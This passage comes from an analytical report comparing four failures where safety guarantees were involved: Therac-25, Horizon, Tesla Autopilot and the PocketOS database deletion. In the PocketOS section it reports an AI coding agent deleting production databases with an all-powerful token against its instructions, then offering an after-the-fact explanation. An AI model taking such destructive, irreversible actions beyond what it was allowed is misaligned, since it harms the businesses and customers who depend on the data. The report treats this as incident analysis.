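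Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agreed with Crane about the main sequence of events. He said the agent had used a token with full permissions and an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. They differed mainly on how to divide the blame, as Cooper stressed the customer's agent and Crane stressed Railway's design. Railway then changed the old route to delay deletions too.

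It also recovered the data, from copies that customers cannot see. Crane's early account accurately described what he could reach himself, but the permanent loss he feared did not happen. The harm was a weekend in which rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Articles written in the first two days, before the recovery, make the incident look considerably worse than it was.

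Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed and broken its instructions. The reply, which many people quoted as a confession, is poor evidence of the cause because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and may have no reliable access to what produced the action. The record of commands and the token's permissions are much better evidence.

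A bounded claim about the agent, such as "stops 95% of destructive commands", would probably have made little difference, since there is no sign that PocketOS weighed the agent's miss rate and decided to do without a recent backup. A plain warning beside the token that it could delete every database and backup in the account would have had a much better chance of changing what the company did.

### Comparing the four cases

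| Case | Did the guarantee change behaviour? | Did it delay diagnosis? | What else was enough to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Probably, when the Tyler hospital resumed treatment | Yes, and Yakima's physicist recorded why | A software error with no hardware protection behind it |
| Horizon | Probably, in investigations and courts | Yes, for years | False shortfalls, hidden evidence and a prosecutor with a financial interest |
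| Tesla | Plausibly for McGee, but unmeasured across the 467 crashes | Little sign of it | Distracted drivers and weak checks on their attention |
| PocketOS | Little sign of it for the agent's guardrails | No | An all-powerful token and backups kept with the original |

The guarantee played the smallest part at PocketOS, where an unstated assumption about a token did more harm than anything a vendor had advertised. Tesla's guarantee probably influenced some drivers, but the published evidence cannot separate its effect from that of their experience with a car that usually drives well.

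Delay is easier to establish than an effect on the original failure. Letters and dates show what AECL told hospitals and what the hospitals did next, but nobody recorded what McGee was thinking as he bent down. Delay may therefore seem more common, relative to other effects, than it is. In the Nimrod case, too, the effect on the people approving the aircraft is much clearer than any effect on its crews.

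In both cases with a long delay, the first sign of failure was a person's complaint. The patient in Marietta told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. Subpostmasters reported that their accounts were wrong, and investigators trusted the computer's figures over their word. A crashed car, an empty database or a stabbing like the one at the school in Utica is much harder to dismiss. An absolute claim is therefore likely to delay diagnosis most when a failure leaves no obvious trace and the maker holds the records that could confirm it.

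Four disasters cannot show how often guarantees cause harm, because people investigate cases where something went badly wrong, not exaggerated claims that made no difference. A company could get a fairer picture by also applying the five questions to its near misses and to complaints that turned out to be mistaken. It should record what it told each person who complained and how long it took to check whether they were right.
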